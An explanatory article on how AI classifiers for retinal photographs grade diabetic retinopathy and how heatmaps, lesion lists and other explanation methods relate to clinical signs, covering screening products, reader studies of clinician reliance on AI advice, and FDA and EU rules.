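# Showing the signs behind an AI diagnosis: explanations for retinal photographs and other medical images

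## Retinal signs, severity grades and what an image classifier reports

A medical image classifier takes a photograph or scan and returns a label, which may be a disease, a severity grade or advice to refer the patient. Explanation methods mark, name or describe the parts of the image that support that label. Retinal photographs are good for studying these methods because doctors use a published rule to diagnose and grade diabetic retinopathy from visible signs.

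Diabetic retinopathy (DR) is the damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina. About one in three people with diabetes have it, according to the International Council of Ophthalmology's *ICO Guidelines for Diabetic Eye Care* (2017). Even advanced DR may cause no symptoms, so health services screen for it.

### What the photograph shows

A fundus photograph is a colour picture of the back of the eye. The optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, appears as a bright oval. The fovea, the point of sharpest vision, is in the middle of the darkest area on the temple side of the disc, as Wei, Qian and Li (2025) describe in *FunBench*, a set of test questions on reading such images. The region around the fovea is the macula. Arteries and veins spread out from the disc across the rest of the picture.

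The earliest sign of DR is usually the microaneurysm, a weak spot in the wall of a capillary that appears as a tiny round red dot. Haemorrhages are red too, and the smallest look so much like microaneurysms that graders often use one term for both. *Diabetic retinopathy classification for supervised machine learning algorithms* gives a rule for telling them apart from the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS), whose grading system is the standard in clinical trials: a microaneurysm measures less than 125 microns and has sharp margins, while a haemorrhage is larger and irregular. Zachariah, Wykes and Yorston (2015), in *Grading diabetic retinopathy (DR) using the Scottish grading protocol*, judge size against a vein in the same photograph. A blot haemorrhage is at least as wide as the widest vein leaving the disc.

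Hard exudates are yellow, waxy deposits of fat and protein left by leaking vessels. *A Deep Learning Model for Classification of Diabetic Retinopathy* (de la Pava, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2021) describes cotton wool spots as yellowish-white with irregular edges. These spots are also called soft exudates, which is misleading because they are swollen nerve fibres at the edge of a patch that has lost its blood supply. They also occur in people with high blood pressure or HIV.

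The remaining signs are changes in the vessels themselves and are harder to see. In venous beading, a vein swells and narrows along its length like a string of beads. Intraretinal microvascular abnormalities (IRMA) are widened remnants of capillaries where the surrounding capillaries have closed. New vessels, which grow in response to the lack of blood, can look very similar to IRMA, but only the new vessels form loops. Graders use a red-free filter, which brings out fine red detail, to find IRMA and microaneurysms.

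### From signs to a grade

The International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy scale has five grades based on these signs. It came out of a workshop of about 30 specialists in April 2002. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (AAO), the ETDRS system had too many levels and rules for everyday use, and most physicians who managed patients with diabetes did not use it. The table follows the version in Cleland (2023), *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale*, and the last column gives the International Council of Ophthalmology's advice for well-resourced health systems.

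| Grade | Signs | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No apparent DR | None | Re-examine in 1–2 years |
| Mild non-proliferative | Microaneurysms only | Re-examine in 6–12 months |
| Moderate non-proliferative | More than microaneurysms (haemorrhages, hard exudates or cotton wool spots), but short of severe | Refer; re-examine in 3–6 months |
| Severe non-proliferative | Any one of: more than 20 haemorrhages in each of the four quadrants; definite venous beading in two or more quadrants; prominent IRMA in one or more quadrants. No proliferative signs | Refer; re-examine within 3 months |
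| Proliferative | New vessels, bleeding into the vitreous or in front of the retina, or both | Refer; re-examine within 1 month |

Clinicians call the severe criteria the 4-2-1 rule, after the number of quadrants each one needs. Some versions give the haemorrhage count as "20 or more". IRMA and venous beading are separate criteria because, in the long-term studies behind the scale, they best predicted which eyes would go on to proliferative disease. *The Role of Different Retinal Imaging Modalities in Predicting Progression* points out that hard or soft exudates do not indicate beading or IRMA, so exudates cannot distinguish a severe eye from a moderate one.

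Graders score macular oedema, or swelling of the macula, separately because it can occur at any stage of DR. A flat photograph cannot show retinal thickness, so they use hard exudates within one disc diameter of the fovea as a proxy for swelling.

In an invented photograph, a reader finds five microaneurysms, eight blot haemorrhages (five in the upper quadrant and three in the lower), a cluster of hard exudates half a disc diameter from the fovea, and one cotton wool spot. The nasal quadrant has a small tangle of fine vessels, which the reader takes to be normal. The veins are smooth and there is no blood in front of the retina.

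The reader grades the eye by working down from the top of the scale. There are no new vessels and no vitreous or preretinal bleeding, so the eye is not proliferative. It is not severe either, because eight haemorrhages are far fewer than that grade requires and the reader has found neither beading nor IRMA. The haemorrhages alone put the eye above mild, so the grade is moderate.

If the report contains only the word "moderate", a reader can't tell whether the eye has one microaneurysm and one cotton wool spot or 15 haemorrhages in every quadrant, 60 in all. The report also omits the position of the exudates, which hinted at macular oedema, a condition that needs its own assessment. A second reader loses the most, because they have to search the whole photograph again and, if they disagree with the grade, can't tell where the two readings differed. With the list of signs, they could go straight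 to the tangle of vessels in the nasal quadrant and decide whether it was IRMA, which would raise the grade to severe even if present in only one quadrant. Part of the grade also rests on the absence of signs, which a mark on the image cannot show.

Such disagreements are common among experts. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) compared the majority grade of three ophthalmologists with a consensus that three retina specialists reached by discussion. Missed microaneurysms accounted for 36% of the 193 discrepancies, and disputes over whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage for another 16%. If there are no other findings, that distinction determines whether the grade is mild or moderate, and therefore whether the patient needs a referral. The specialists also found that the written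 definitions did not clearly separate moderate from severe when a macula-centred photograph showed numerous haemorrhages.

### How a classifier arrives at the same word

A classifier can grade a retinal photograph as "moderate" without any step that detects a haemorrhage. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016) describes a well-known system of this kind, trained at Google on 128,175 fundus photographs, each graded three to seven times by ophthalmologists or senior trainees. The training data consisted only of images and grades, with no lesion outlines or definition of a microaneurysm.

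The network is a mathematical function with 22 million adjustable numbers that computes a severity from the brightness values of the pixels. At first its answers are useless. After each photograph, the training program compares the network's answer with the doctors' grade and shifts the adjustable numbers slightly to reduce the error. It goes through the whole collection many times. Early steps in the network combine neighbouring pixels into local patterns, and later steps combine those into patterns across the whole image. For each question, such as whether the image shows moderate or worse DR, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1, which the developers read as a probability.

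This method predicts the label very well. On 8,788 photographs from American screening sites, at a setting chosen for screening, the system caught 97.5% of the cases that needed referral and correctly cleared 93.4% of the others. Gulshan and colleagues thought the network had probably learned to recognise lesions from the local patterns. But they wrote that the exact features were still unknown, and that it might be relying on something doctors ignore.

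Krause and colleagues extended the system to all five grades, so it had to turn five probabilities into one grade. They used a cascade of thresholds, in which the program checks proliferative DR first, then severe, moderate and mild, and reports the first grade whose probability passes its threshold. Suppose the invented photograph gets 0.04 for proliferative, 0.18 for severe and 0.55 for moderate, and the thresholds are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.30. The program reports "moderate". If the developers lower the threshold for severe to 0.15 to miss fewer severe cases, the program reports "severe" for the same photograph, although the signs in it have not changed. Krause and colleagues set their system for very high sensitivity, and of the 56 images on which it differed from the specialists by two grades or more, it graded 53 too high.

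The training labels can also be less precise than they look. Many of the added photographs came from clinics that took three pictures of each eye and gave the eye a single grade, which Krause and colleagues applied to each picture. A photograph could therefore be labelled "moderate" because of a haemorrhage visible only in one of the other two pictures.

Developers have tried several ways to show the signs alongside the label. A heatmap, calculated after the model is trained, colours regions of the image by their estimated contribution to the output. A class evidence map also scores regions, but the model computes its output from those scores. Segmentation marks the pixels that belong to each lesion or structure. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named signs, then computes the diagnosis from those predictions. A counterfactual image is a copy of the photograph, edited to show what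 would change the output. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can describe its findings in words.

### Four questions about a displayed sign

When one of these methods highlights a haemorrhage, there are four questions to answer: whether the haemorrhage is really there, whether the model used it, whether it supports the diagnosis, and whether showing it leads the reader to a better decision. People often treat these as one question, but a yes to any of them does not answer the others.

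It can be hard to tell by eye whether a sign is present. Dust on a camera lens can look like a microaneurysm, and artefacts caused 20% of the discrepancies that Krause and colleagues examined. A classifier may also respond to the dust, and an accurate display of what it responded to would then mark a spot that is not a sign.

A reader cannot tell from the photograph whether the model used a sign. The 2016 Google network worked on images shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, and at that size a microaneurysm may cover a single pixel or less. A circle around one on the full-size photograph might therefore mark something that had almost vanished before the network received the image. A more direct check is to erase the marked region, run the classifier again and see whether the output changes. But this treats the parts of an image as if they contributed independently. If the photograph shows eight haemorrhages,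 erasing one may change the output very little even if the model relies heavily on haemorrhages.

A model can also base its diagnosis on signs that don't support it. In *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Based on Neural-Symbolic Learning*, Jang, Girard and Thiery (2021) describe a system in which one network outlines lesions and a second computes the grade only from the number of lesions of each type and size. In one sample result, the system lists one microaneurysm, five haemorrhages and four soft exudates, and grades the image "mild". On the international scale, mild means microaneurysms only, so the listed signs, if they are real, contradict the grade.

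*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. The paper is about language software, but the distinction also applies to images. An ophthalmologist who approves of a display because it marks real haemorrhages, and because haemorrhages fit the grade, has judged its plausibility. Its faithfulness depends only on whether the model used those haemorrhages. A separate lesion detector running beside a classifier could produce a convincing display by marking every haemorrhage correctly, even if the classifier relied on something else.

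Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when people act on the belief that it reflects the model's reasoning. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) raises the same concern about deceiving users. Asking experts whether a display looks right therefore does not test its faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg want models with built-in explanations to face the same tests as any others. They would measure how faithful a method is on particular tasks and inputs rather than expect perfect faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so each test of faithfulness relies on its own assumptions.

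Testing whether a display improves decisions requires an experiment on people. In a reader study, clinicians interpret the same or matched images with and without an aid, and researchers score their answers against a reference standard, the diagnosis treated as correct. The scores depend heavily on that standard. In the work by Krause and colleagues, three retina specialists working individually caught only 74% to 82% of the cases that they later graded moderate or worse by consensus. If one specialist's grades were the standard, a reader who spotted a subtle haemorrhage that the specialist had missed could easily be marked wrong.

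Better scores in such a study would still not show that the display was faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlights would have nothing to do with how the program worked, but people would do better with them because the highlighted punctuation would make them doubt the wrong answers. A retinal heatmap could help in the same way if it happened to fall on real lesions mostly when the grade was correct.

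## Screening systems that report only a referral result

Several AI systems that clinics use to screen for DR give a referral result without showing the signs behind it. The first was IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in April 2018. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), it returned one of two results. A positive result meant that the patient had more than mild DR and should see an eye care professional, and a negative result advised screening again in a year. The Hospitalist, a medical news site, reported that it was the first authorised device to give a screening decision without needing a clinician to interpret the image.

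### What a primary care clinic sees

*IDx-DR*, the consultancy Innolitics' copy of the FDA's decision summary, describes how a clinic uses the system. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc and one on the macula, and sends them over the internet to the manufacturer's server. If the photographs are too poor to analyse, the software gives advice on taking better ones. Otherwise, it reports whether the patient has more than mild diabetic retinopathy.

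That result covers a wide range of disease. The invented photograph in the previous section, with its eight haemorrhages, would be reported as "more than mild", and so would an eye with new vessels and bleeding into the vitreous. The second eye is far more urgent, but the result does not distinguish between them, so the FDA's summary advises immediate referral for every positive result.

The FDA's summary describes a design that can analyse the specific disease features that matter to a retina specialist, but the clinic receives only a yes or no result. The lack of a list of signs may therefore not be due to a limit of the software.

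A short answer makes sense because the user is not an eye specialist. In the trial that supported the authorisation, the camera operators had to confirm that they had never photographed an eye before, and they had four hours of training. Someone with that background can't tell a microaneurysm from dust on the lens, and a family doctor is unlikely to do much better. The user also has only one decision to make, which is whether to refer the patient. A doctor who read "eight haemorrhages, one cotton wool spot" would refer the patient, just as they would after reading "refer". The maker's brochure, Digital Diagnostics' *Closing the Care Gap* (2025), advertises that existing clinic staff run the test and that no specialist has to read the photographs again.

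Later products have made the test quicker or more portable. EyeArt, which the FDA cleared in 2020, reports in under 60 seconds whether referable or vision-threatening DR is present, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology. AEYE-DS works with a handheld camera and one photograph per eye, according to Eyewire's *FDA Clears AEYE Health’s Autonomous AI for Portable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*. In August 2026, Nordic Life Science's *Revenio’s iCare DRSplus powers first FDA-cleared AI screening tool for diabetic retinopathy* reported the clearance of another system for primary care, iPredict-DR.

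A clinic that is shown no signs to check can rely only on how often the result is right. The IDx-DR trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, and the researchers could fully analyse 819. Three readers at a specialist centre graded a separate, wider set of photographs on the ETDRS scale, and their majority grade was the reference standard. They found more than mild diabetic retinopathy in 198 people. The software detected 173 of these (87.4%) and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (89.5%).

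The software gave 238 positive results, of which 65 were wrong, and 581 negative results, of which 25 were wrong. It caught everyone with retinopathy at level 43 or above on the ETDRS scale, so the 25 patients it missed had less severe disease.

An eye specialist soon discovers a false positive when examining the patient. The patient makes an extra visit, though the FDA points out that people with diabetes should have a yearly eye examination anyway. A false negative is harder to discover because the clinic tells the patient to come back in a year and nobody looks at the photographs again. The FDA accepted this risk because DR usually progresses slowly and the next screening offers another chance to find it. A list of signs would probably not have helped those 25 patients, since it would have gone to someone who could not check it against the photograph.

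### The trial in Tanzania

A randomised trial in Tanzania shows that a referral result alone can bring more patients to specialist care, and sooner. Researchers from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) and the Kilimanjaro Christian Medical Centre recruited 2,378 people at 24 hospitals, according to LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026). Half had AI-supported screening and half had the standard service. Among those with referable diabetic retinopathy (DR), 35.9% of the AI group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the standard group. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* reports that those who attended came after an average of 10.9 days in the AI group and 36.9 days in the standard group.

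Cleland, Makupa and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing an artificial intelligence system into a diabetic eye screening programme*, describe how the programme's photographer uses the software SELENA+. The photographer, who learned the system in under an hour, drags the image files into a window and clicks "submit". A few seconds later the software returns "Referable" or "Non-referable". The paper describes no marks on the photograph and no list of signs.

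The photographer then explains the result to the patient, which had not been part of the job before. The counselling followed a script that the researchers developed with the help of focus groups of people with diabetes. According to Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*, the script covered what DR is, that it can cause loss of vision, how the referral works, and that there are safe and effective treatments. This is all general information about the disease. If a patient asked what was wrong with their own eye, the photographer could not answer from the result on the screen.

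The AI group got both a faster result and a conversation in person, so the trial cannot separate the effects of the two. In the standard service, a trainee ophthalmologist graded the photographs later, and staff passed on the result by text or phone, typically after two to four weeks. The phone calls used the same script as the AI group's conversations. Many older and poorer people in the region have little or no access to a telephone, so some patients in the standard group may have been very hard to reach. The eight-week limit also left that group less time to attend after hearing the result, though the researchers chose it partly because a shorter limit would have been even more unfair to the standard service.

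A smaller trial in Rwanda, which randomised 275 people whom an AI system had marked for referral, supports the same conclusion. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review, reports that 51.5% followed the referral advice when they received it at once, compared with 39.6% when they waited for a human grader. The difference was barely statistically significant.

The benefit in both countries seems to come largely from the speed of the result. Tanzania has 0.8 ophthalmologists per million people, against a world average of 31.7, so a human grader can rarely give an answer on the spot. About 64% of the Tanzanian AI group still did not attend the hospital within eight weeks. Seeing a haemorrhage in their own eye might make patients more likely to go, but nobody tested this, as neither trial had a group that saw the signs behind the result.

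Another weakness in the Tanzanian programme is that SELENA+ detects only referable DR, so it can return "Non-referable" for an eye with advanced glaucoma. Cleland and colleagues note that a human grader would typically catch such a case and refer the patient, and most of the people screened are over 50, an age at which other eye diseases are common. They therefore doubt that the programme can run without human graders until the software covers more conditions. A patient could easily take "Non-referable" to mean that their eyes are healthy, and a list of DR signs would not correct this because the list would not include glaucoma either.

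### Ophthalmologists who have to agree or disagree

An ophthalmologist can read the photograph and may have to confirm the result, overrule it or explain it to the patient. The word "referable" is much less useful to them because it gives even less information than a grade alone.

Kashiwagi, Toyoura and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists’ judgments in glaucoma*, write that one reason many doctors are reluctant to use AI is that most systems report a judgement without enough evidence to convince a physician. When a doctor makes a diagnosis from an image, by contrast, colleagues can check it against published guidelines. This explanation for doctors' reluctance is the researchers' reading of the literature. Their questionnaire asked participants about the influence of AI, whether it felt threatening and what they expected of it, but not about explanations.

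Their experiment does show how ophthalmologists respond to an AI label given without an explanation. The disease was glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve. The researchers collected 120 fundus photographs: 30 of eyes without glaucoma and 30 each of mild, moderate and severe cases. Forty-five ophthalmologists, some of them trainees, had 30 seconds per photograph to choose one of the four categories. At least a week later they saw the same photographs in a different order, this time with an AI judgement on the screen.

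The researchers wrote the AI's answers themselves instead of using a real system. They made 30% of the answers wrong, always by one level of severity, so that a healthy eye was labelled "mild glaucoma" or a severe case "moderate". The participants had been told that the system was highly accurate. They saw its answer with no marks on the photograph and no reasons.

The readers' overall accuracy rose from 48.4% to 59.6%. Trainees improved by 14.2 percentage points and experts by 8.6. But readers did much better when the AI was right than when it was wrong, and this gap was larger for trainees.

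| Readers and photographs | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees, all photographs | 66.5% | 41.5% |
| Experts, all photographs | 62.3% | 52.7% |
| Trainees, eyes without glaucoma | 84.6% | 51.5% |
| Experts, eyes without glaucoma | 89.7% | 81.0% |

The clearest case is healthy eyes that the AI called glaucomatous, where trainees gave the correct answer only about half the time. Experts mostly kept to their own view, and the difference in their results for healthy eyes was not statistically significant. Accepting wrong AI advice is called over-reliance, and it is the usual worry about such systems.

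The ophthalmologists also made the opposite mistake, under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice. When the AI was right, they still gave a different answer more than a third of the time. Since 70% of the AI's answers were right, a reader who copied them all would have scored 70%, about ten points more than the ophthalmologists did. They took slightly longer when the AI was wrong, 9.3 seconds against 8.5, so they may have sensed that something was off, but they weren't good at turning that hesitation into the right decision.

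The harm from the wrong answers is less certain than it appears from the table. Kashiwagi and colleagues found no significant difference, for the group as a whole, between the readers' accuracy under wrong advice and their accuracy in the first round. Much of the gap may therefore come from good advice helping, with bad advice doing less damage on average. No group read the photographs twice without AI, so some of the overall gain could come from practice. The researchers also planted the errors, whereas a real system might fail more often on photographs that people find hard too.

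The experiment can't show whether the readers needed to see the signs, because every participant saw the same label without them. Glaucoma severity would also be a difficult test for a display of signs. The correct answers came from a visual field test, which measures how much of the surrounding scene a patient can see, and a photograph of the optic disc may not show exactly where an eye falls on that scale. Marks on the disc might help a reader reject "mild glaucoma" for a healthy eye but not help them tell moderate glaucoma from severe.

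### Validation in place of explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that developers should validate medical AI thoroughly and should not be required to provide explanations. Doctors already rely on laboratory tests whose chemistry they could not describe, because someone has measured how often the tests are wrong. If a classifier catches 87% of cases in a careful trial, an explanation does not raise that figure. An explanation may even do harm if it is plausible but does not reflect how the classifier reached its result, and heatmaps can have this fault.

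The FDA took much the same approach to IDx-DR. As a condition of authorisation, the maker had to supply accuracy figures for each result, tests of whether different operators and cameras gave the same result, a training programme and warnings about what the software does not detect. The conditions did not require the software to show a clinic which signs it had found. In the consistency test, 24 people each went through the whole procedure ten times, and 23 got the same result every time.

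Validating such a system takes more than a single trial, though. When the Tanzanian researchers chose their system, no licensed product had been trained on African data. They relied on a study from neighbouring Zambia, in which SELENA+ detected about 92% of referable cases and correctly identified 89% of the others as not needing referral. In August 2026 the same group published a comparison of four commercial systems on patients in Tanzania. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* concludes that such products can differ meaningfully in accuracy, and that screening programmes should compare them on representative data before choosing one. A health service that wants to do without explanations therefore needs accuracy figures for its own patients.

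Accuracy figures are averages across patients. In the IDx-DR trial, about 73% of the 238 positive results were correct. An ophthalmologist who receives one of these patients knows that the result has roughly a one in four chance of being wrong, but nothing in it suggests whether this patient is one of the 65 false positives. Marking the signs on the image could help. If the software had counted specks of dust as haemorrhages, a specialist looking at the marks could see the error and dismiss that result.

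Supporters of validation can partly answer that a system can identify some doubtful cases without explaining its results. IDx-DR gives no result when the photographs are too poor. In the trial, it gave none for 38 people whom the reading centre could grade. Ten of them had more than mild DR, so the FDA was right to insist that such patients be tested again or referred. A developer could also display the model's probability, which would distinguish a borderline positive from one with a high probability. Both measures can warn about an individual patient, but neither shows the ophthalmologist where to look, and a model can give a wrong result with high confidence.

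Much of this disagreement depends on who receives the result. In a clinic where nobody can recognise a haemorrhage, a list of signs does not protect patients, and the money is better spent on validation. An ophthalmologist who has to overrule the software when it is wrong needs something to check, and the glaucoma experiment suggests that a label alone is not enough. Only reader studies can show whether marking the signs is enough. Trainees also have to learn to find the signs without help.

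### What the rules require

American law contains a test that sounds like a duty to explain. In December 2016, Congress exempted some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the FDA applies the exemption. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one that was three weeks old.

Software has to meet four criteria to qualify. AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* quotes three of them: the software displays or analyses medical information, it supports a health professional's decision about a patient, and it lets that professional "independently review the basis for the recommendations". The last criterion is meant to keep the professional from relying primarily on the software. According to the National Law Review, the FDA also considers how urgent the decision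 is and how far the software automates it. A doctor with seconds to act may not have time to review the reasons, even if they are on the screen.

The remaining criterion excludes from the exemption any software that acquires, processes or analyses a medical image. A DR classifier therefore counts as a medical device however good its explanations are, so a developer can't avoid regulation by adding a list of haemorrhages. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, describes this division between "non-device" software, which is exempt, and "device" software, which the FDA regulates.

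Oddly, exempt software must let a clinician review the basis of its advice, but an autonomous retinal device has no such obligation, even though it replaces the clinician's reading altogether. The device falls under a separate rule for retinal diagnostic software, which the FDA created when it authorised IDx-DR. That rule requires evidence that the device works and labelling that describes its output and accuracy. This is reasonable for a primary care clinic, which can rely on the evidence of accuracy where other settings would rely on a reviewer. It is less useful to a specialist who has to decide whether the software is right about one patient.

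The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more general. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This requirement has not yet taken effect, and its wording leaves unclear what retinal screening systems must show. A nurse can interpret "refer" without seeing any lesions, but an ophthalmologist might reasonably say that they need to see the lesions to interpret the result.

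## A severity grade with a heatmap: Google's 2019 reader study

Researchers at Google added a heatmap to the AI's grade to give ophthalmologists more information. Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, asked ten ophthalmologists to grade fundus photographs with no help, with the AI's grades, or with the grades and a heatmap. The grades alone made the readers more accurate. With both the grades and the heatmap, they were more accurate than unaided readers for patients with diabetic retinopathy but less accurate for patients without it.

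The heatmaps came from integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017. How the method works largely determines what a reader can learn from such a map.

### How integrated gradients shares out the credit

The simplest measure of a pixel's influence is the gradient, which is how much the model's output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. But the gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to the photograph. If the photograph shows so much disease that the output is already close to 1, a small change to any one haemorrhage barely affects the output, so every gradient is close to zero.

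Integrated gradients gets round this by starting from a baseline, usually a blank image. The program creates a series of images that lead in a straight line from the baseline to the photograph, like a picture slowly fading in. It calculates the gradient for every pixel at each step and takes the average. Then it multiplies that average by the difference between the pixel's value in the photograph and its value in the baseline:

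Aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here Aᵢ is the contribution of pixel i, x is the photograph, b is the baseline, F is the model's output and α is the fraction of the way along the path. The program approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. *Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology* (Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues, 2021) gives 20 to 300 steps as the usual range and uses 256.

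The pixels' contributions add up to F(x) − F(b), the change in output between the baseline and the photograph. This is because the output's rate of change at each point on the path is the sum of the pixels' gradients, each multiplied by how fast that pixel is changing. Adding up the resulting small changes along the whole path gives the total change.

A model with only two pixels, p and q, illustrates the method. Each pixel is 1 if there is a haemorrhage at that spot and 0 if there is none. The output is p + q − pq, which is 1 if either or both haemorrhages are present. When both are present, the gradient for p is 1 − q, which is zero, and erasing p doesn't change the output either. By both checks p appears irrelevant, and so does q, although the diagnosis depends entirely on these two pixels.

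With integrated gradients, both pixels rise together from 0 to 1. At 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the way, the gradient for p is 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, so p gets a contribution of 0.5. By the same calculation, q also gets 0.5, and the two add up to 1, the full change in output. This is a sensible way to divide the credit, but it doesn't show that either haemorrhage would have been enough on its own.

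### What the map leaves out

Suppose a classifier gives the invented photograph from the first section a probability of 0.82 for moderate or worse DR, and gives the blank baseline 0.02. The contributions must add up to 0.80. They might be distributed like this:

| Region of the photograph | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Five haemorrhages, upper quadrant | 0.34 |
| Three haemorrhages, lower quadrant | 0.16 |
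| Hard exudates near the fovea | 0.22 |
| Cotton wool spot | 0.05 |
| Five microaneurysms | 0.02 |
| Optic disc | 0.06 |
| Tangle of fine vessels, nasal quadrant | −0.03 |
| Everything else | −0.02 |
| Total | 0.80 |

A heatmap contains the numbers but leaves out the words in the left-hand column. The program shows one value for each pixel as a strength of colour. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* (Biswas, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's version as a semi-transparent green layer over a grey copy of the photograph. Haemorrhages, which are red, and exudates, which are yellow, would both appear green, so the reader would need the colour photograph to tell them apart.

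The map does not show how many haemorrhages there are either, although the severe grade depends on a count in each quadrant. A strong patch in the upper quadrant could come from five haemorrhages or from one that the model weighted heavily. The grading scale for DR does not refer to the optic disc itself, and the map does not show why the disc raised the probability.

The most important information lost is about the tangle of vessels, which might be IRMA. A reader can't tell from a contribution of −0.03 whether the model treated the tangle as normal vessels or barely responded to it. Some displays would also hide the minus sign. Ayhan and colleagues, for example, dropped it from their gradient-based maps, so evidence against disease would look the same as evidence for it.

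The baseline also affects the result. If the baseline is black, a dark pixel gets a small multiplier because it differs little from the baseline, however much its darkness matters to the model. Haemorrhages are darker than the surrounding retina, so some of the credit for a haemorrhage may go to the brighter pixels beside it.

### Why Grad-CAM can miss a microaneurysm

Grad-CAM, another widely used method, draws its map from a late stage of the network, where the photograph has become a stack of small grids. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe the calculation in *A Comprehensive Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computer Vision*. For each grid, the program calculates how much the score for a grade would change if each value rose, and averages the results to get a weight. It then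 multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together and sets any negative values to zero. In symbols, with Aₖ for grid k and wₖ for its weight, the map is max(0, Σ wₖAₖ).

The grids are coarse. Biswas and colleagues used photographs of 672 by 672 pixels and a network, MobileNet, whose last grids are 32 times smaller in each direction. Each grid therefore has 21 by 21 cells, and each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, while a microaneurysm at this resolution may be only a few pixels wide. When the program enlarges the map to fit the photograph, a cell that responded to a microaneurysm becomes a broad blur over mostly healthy retina. A single microaneurysm may also be too faint to raise the value of its cell. Grad-CAM can therefore direct a reader to a region, but it is poor at locating microaneurysms, the only sign of mild DR.

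### Ten ophthalmologists, three conditions

The readers in Google's study were five general ophthalmologists, four retina specialists and one doctor training in retina. They graded 1,796 photographs from 1,612 people with diabetes on the five-grade international scale, working in all three conditions. In the grades-only condition they saw a chart of the model's score for each grade, and in the third condition they saw the same chart and the heatmap. The reference standard was a consensus grade from specialists.

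The table shows how well the readers separated moderate or worse DR from everything else, averaged across readers, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Condition | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 79.4% (72.3–86.5) | 96.6% (95.9–97.4) |
| Grades only | 87.5% (85.1–89.9) | 96.1% (95.5–96.7) |
| Grades plus heatmap | 88.7% (84.9–92.5) | 95.5% (94.8–96.1) |

Out of 1,000 people with moderate or worse DR, unassisted readers would catch 794. They would catch 875 with the grades, and 887 with the grades and heatmap. The grades account for 81 of the 93 additional cases, and the other 12 may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for grades alone lies entirely inside the one for grades plus heatmap. Sayres and colleagues concluded that for most cases the heatmap made the aid no more effective. Out of 1,000 people without moderate or worse DR, readers would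 wrongly refer 34 unassisted, 39 with the grades, and 45 with the grades and heatmap.

The chart gave readers more information than a single label would have. *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018), Google's announcement of the study, describes two examples, neither of which involved a heatmap. In one, the specialists graded an eye moderate, but two of the three ophthalmologists who read it unassisted saw no DR. The model's highest score was also for no DR, but it gave some weight to moderate, and all three readers who saw its scores chose moderate. Sayres and Krause suggest that the lower score for moderate may have prompted them to look more carefully. In the other example, an eye with proliferative disease, two of three unassisted readers missed the vision-threatening signs, while all three readers with the model's scores caught them.

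These cases suggest that ophthalmologists can often find the signs themselves once they have a reason to search harder. This may be why the heatmap added so little, but the heatmaps may also have been not very good, and the study can't distinguish between the two explanations. No group saw a heatmap without the grades or a deliberately misplaced heatmap. Misplaced heatmaps would have shown whether the position of the highlights mattered.

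Both kinds of help made grading slower. Reading times fell in every condition as the experiment went on, most sharply with the heatmap, so some of the delay probably came from unfamiliarity. Nale (2018), in a conference news report, put the extra time at 10 to 30 seconds per image in an earlier version of the study with nine ophthalmologists. Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading*, also describe a nine-reader version, with 1,804 images, and its accuracy figures do not belong with those in the table.

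### Highlights on a healthy eye

Accuracy for patients without DR fell by a statistically significant amount (P = 0.006), but specificity hardly changed. Accuracy here meant choosing the exact grade out of five, while specificity measured how often readers correctly ruled out moderate or worse disease. Grading a healthy eye as "mild" therefore lowered accuracy but not specificity. Many of the extra errors may have been of this kind, which would affect the patient's record and the date of the next examination more than referral.

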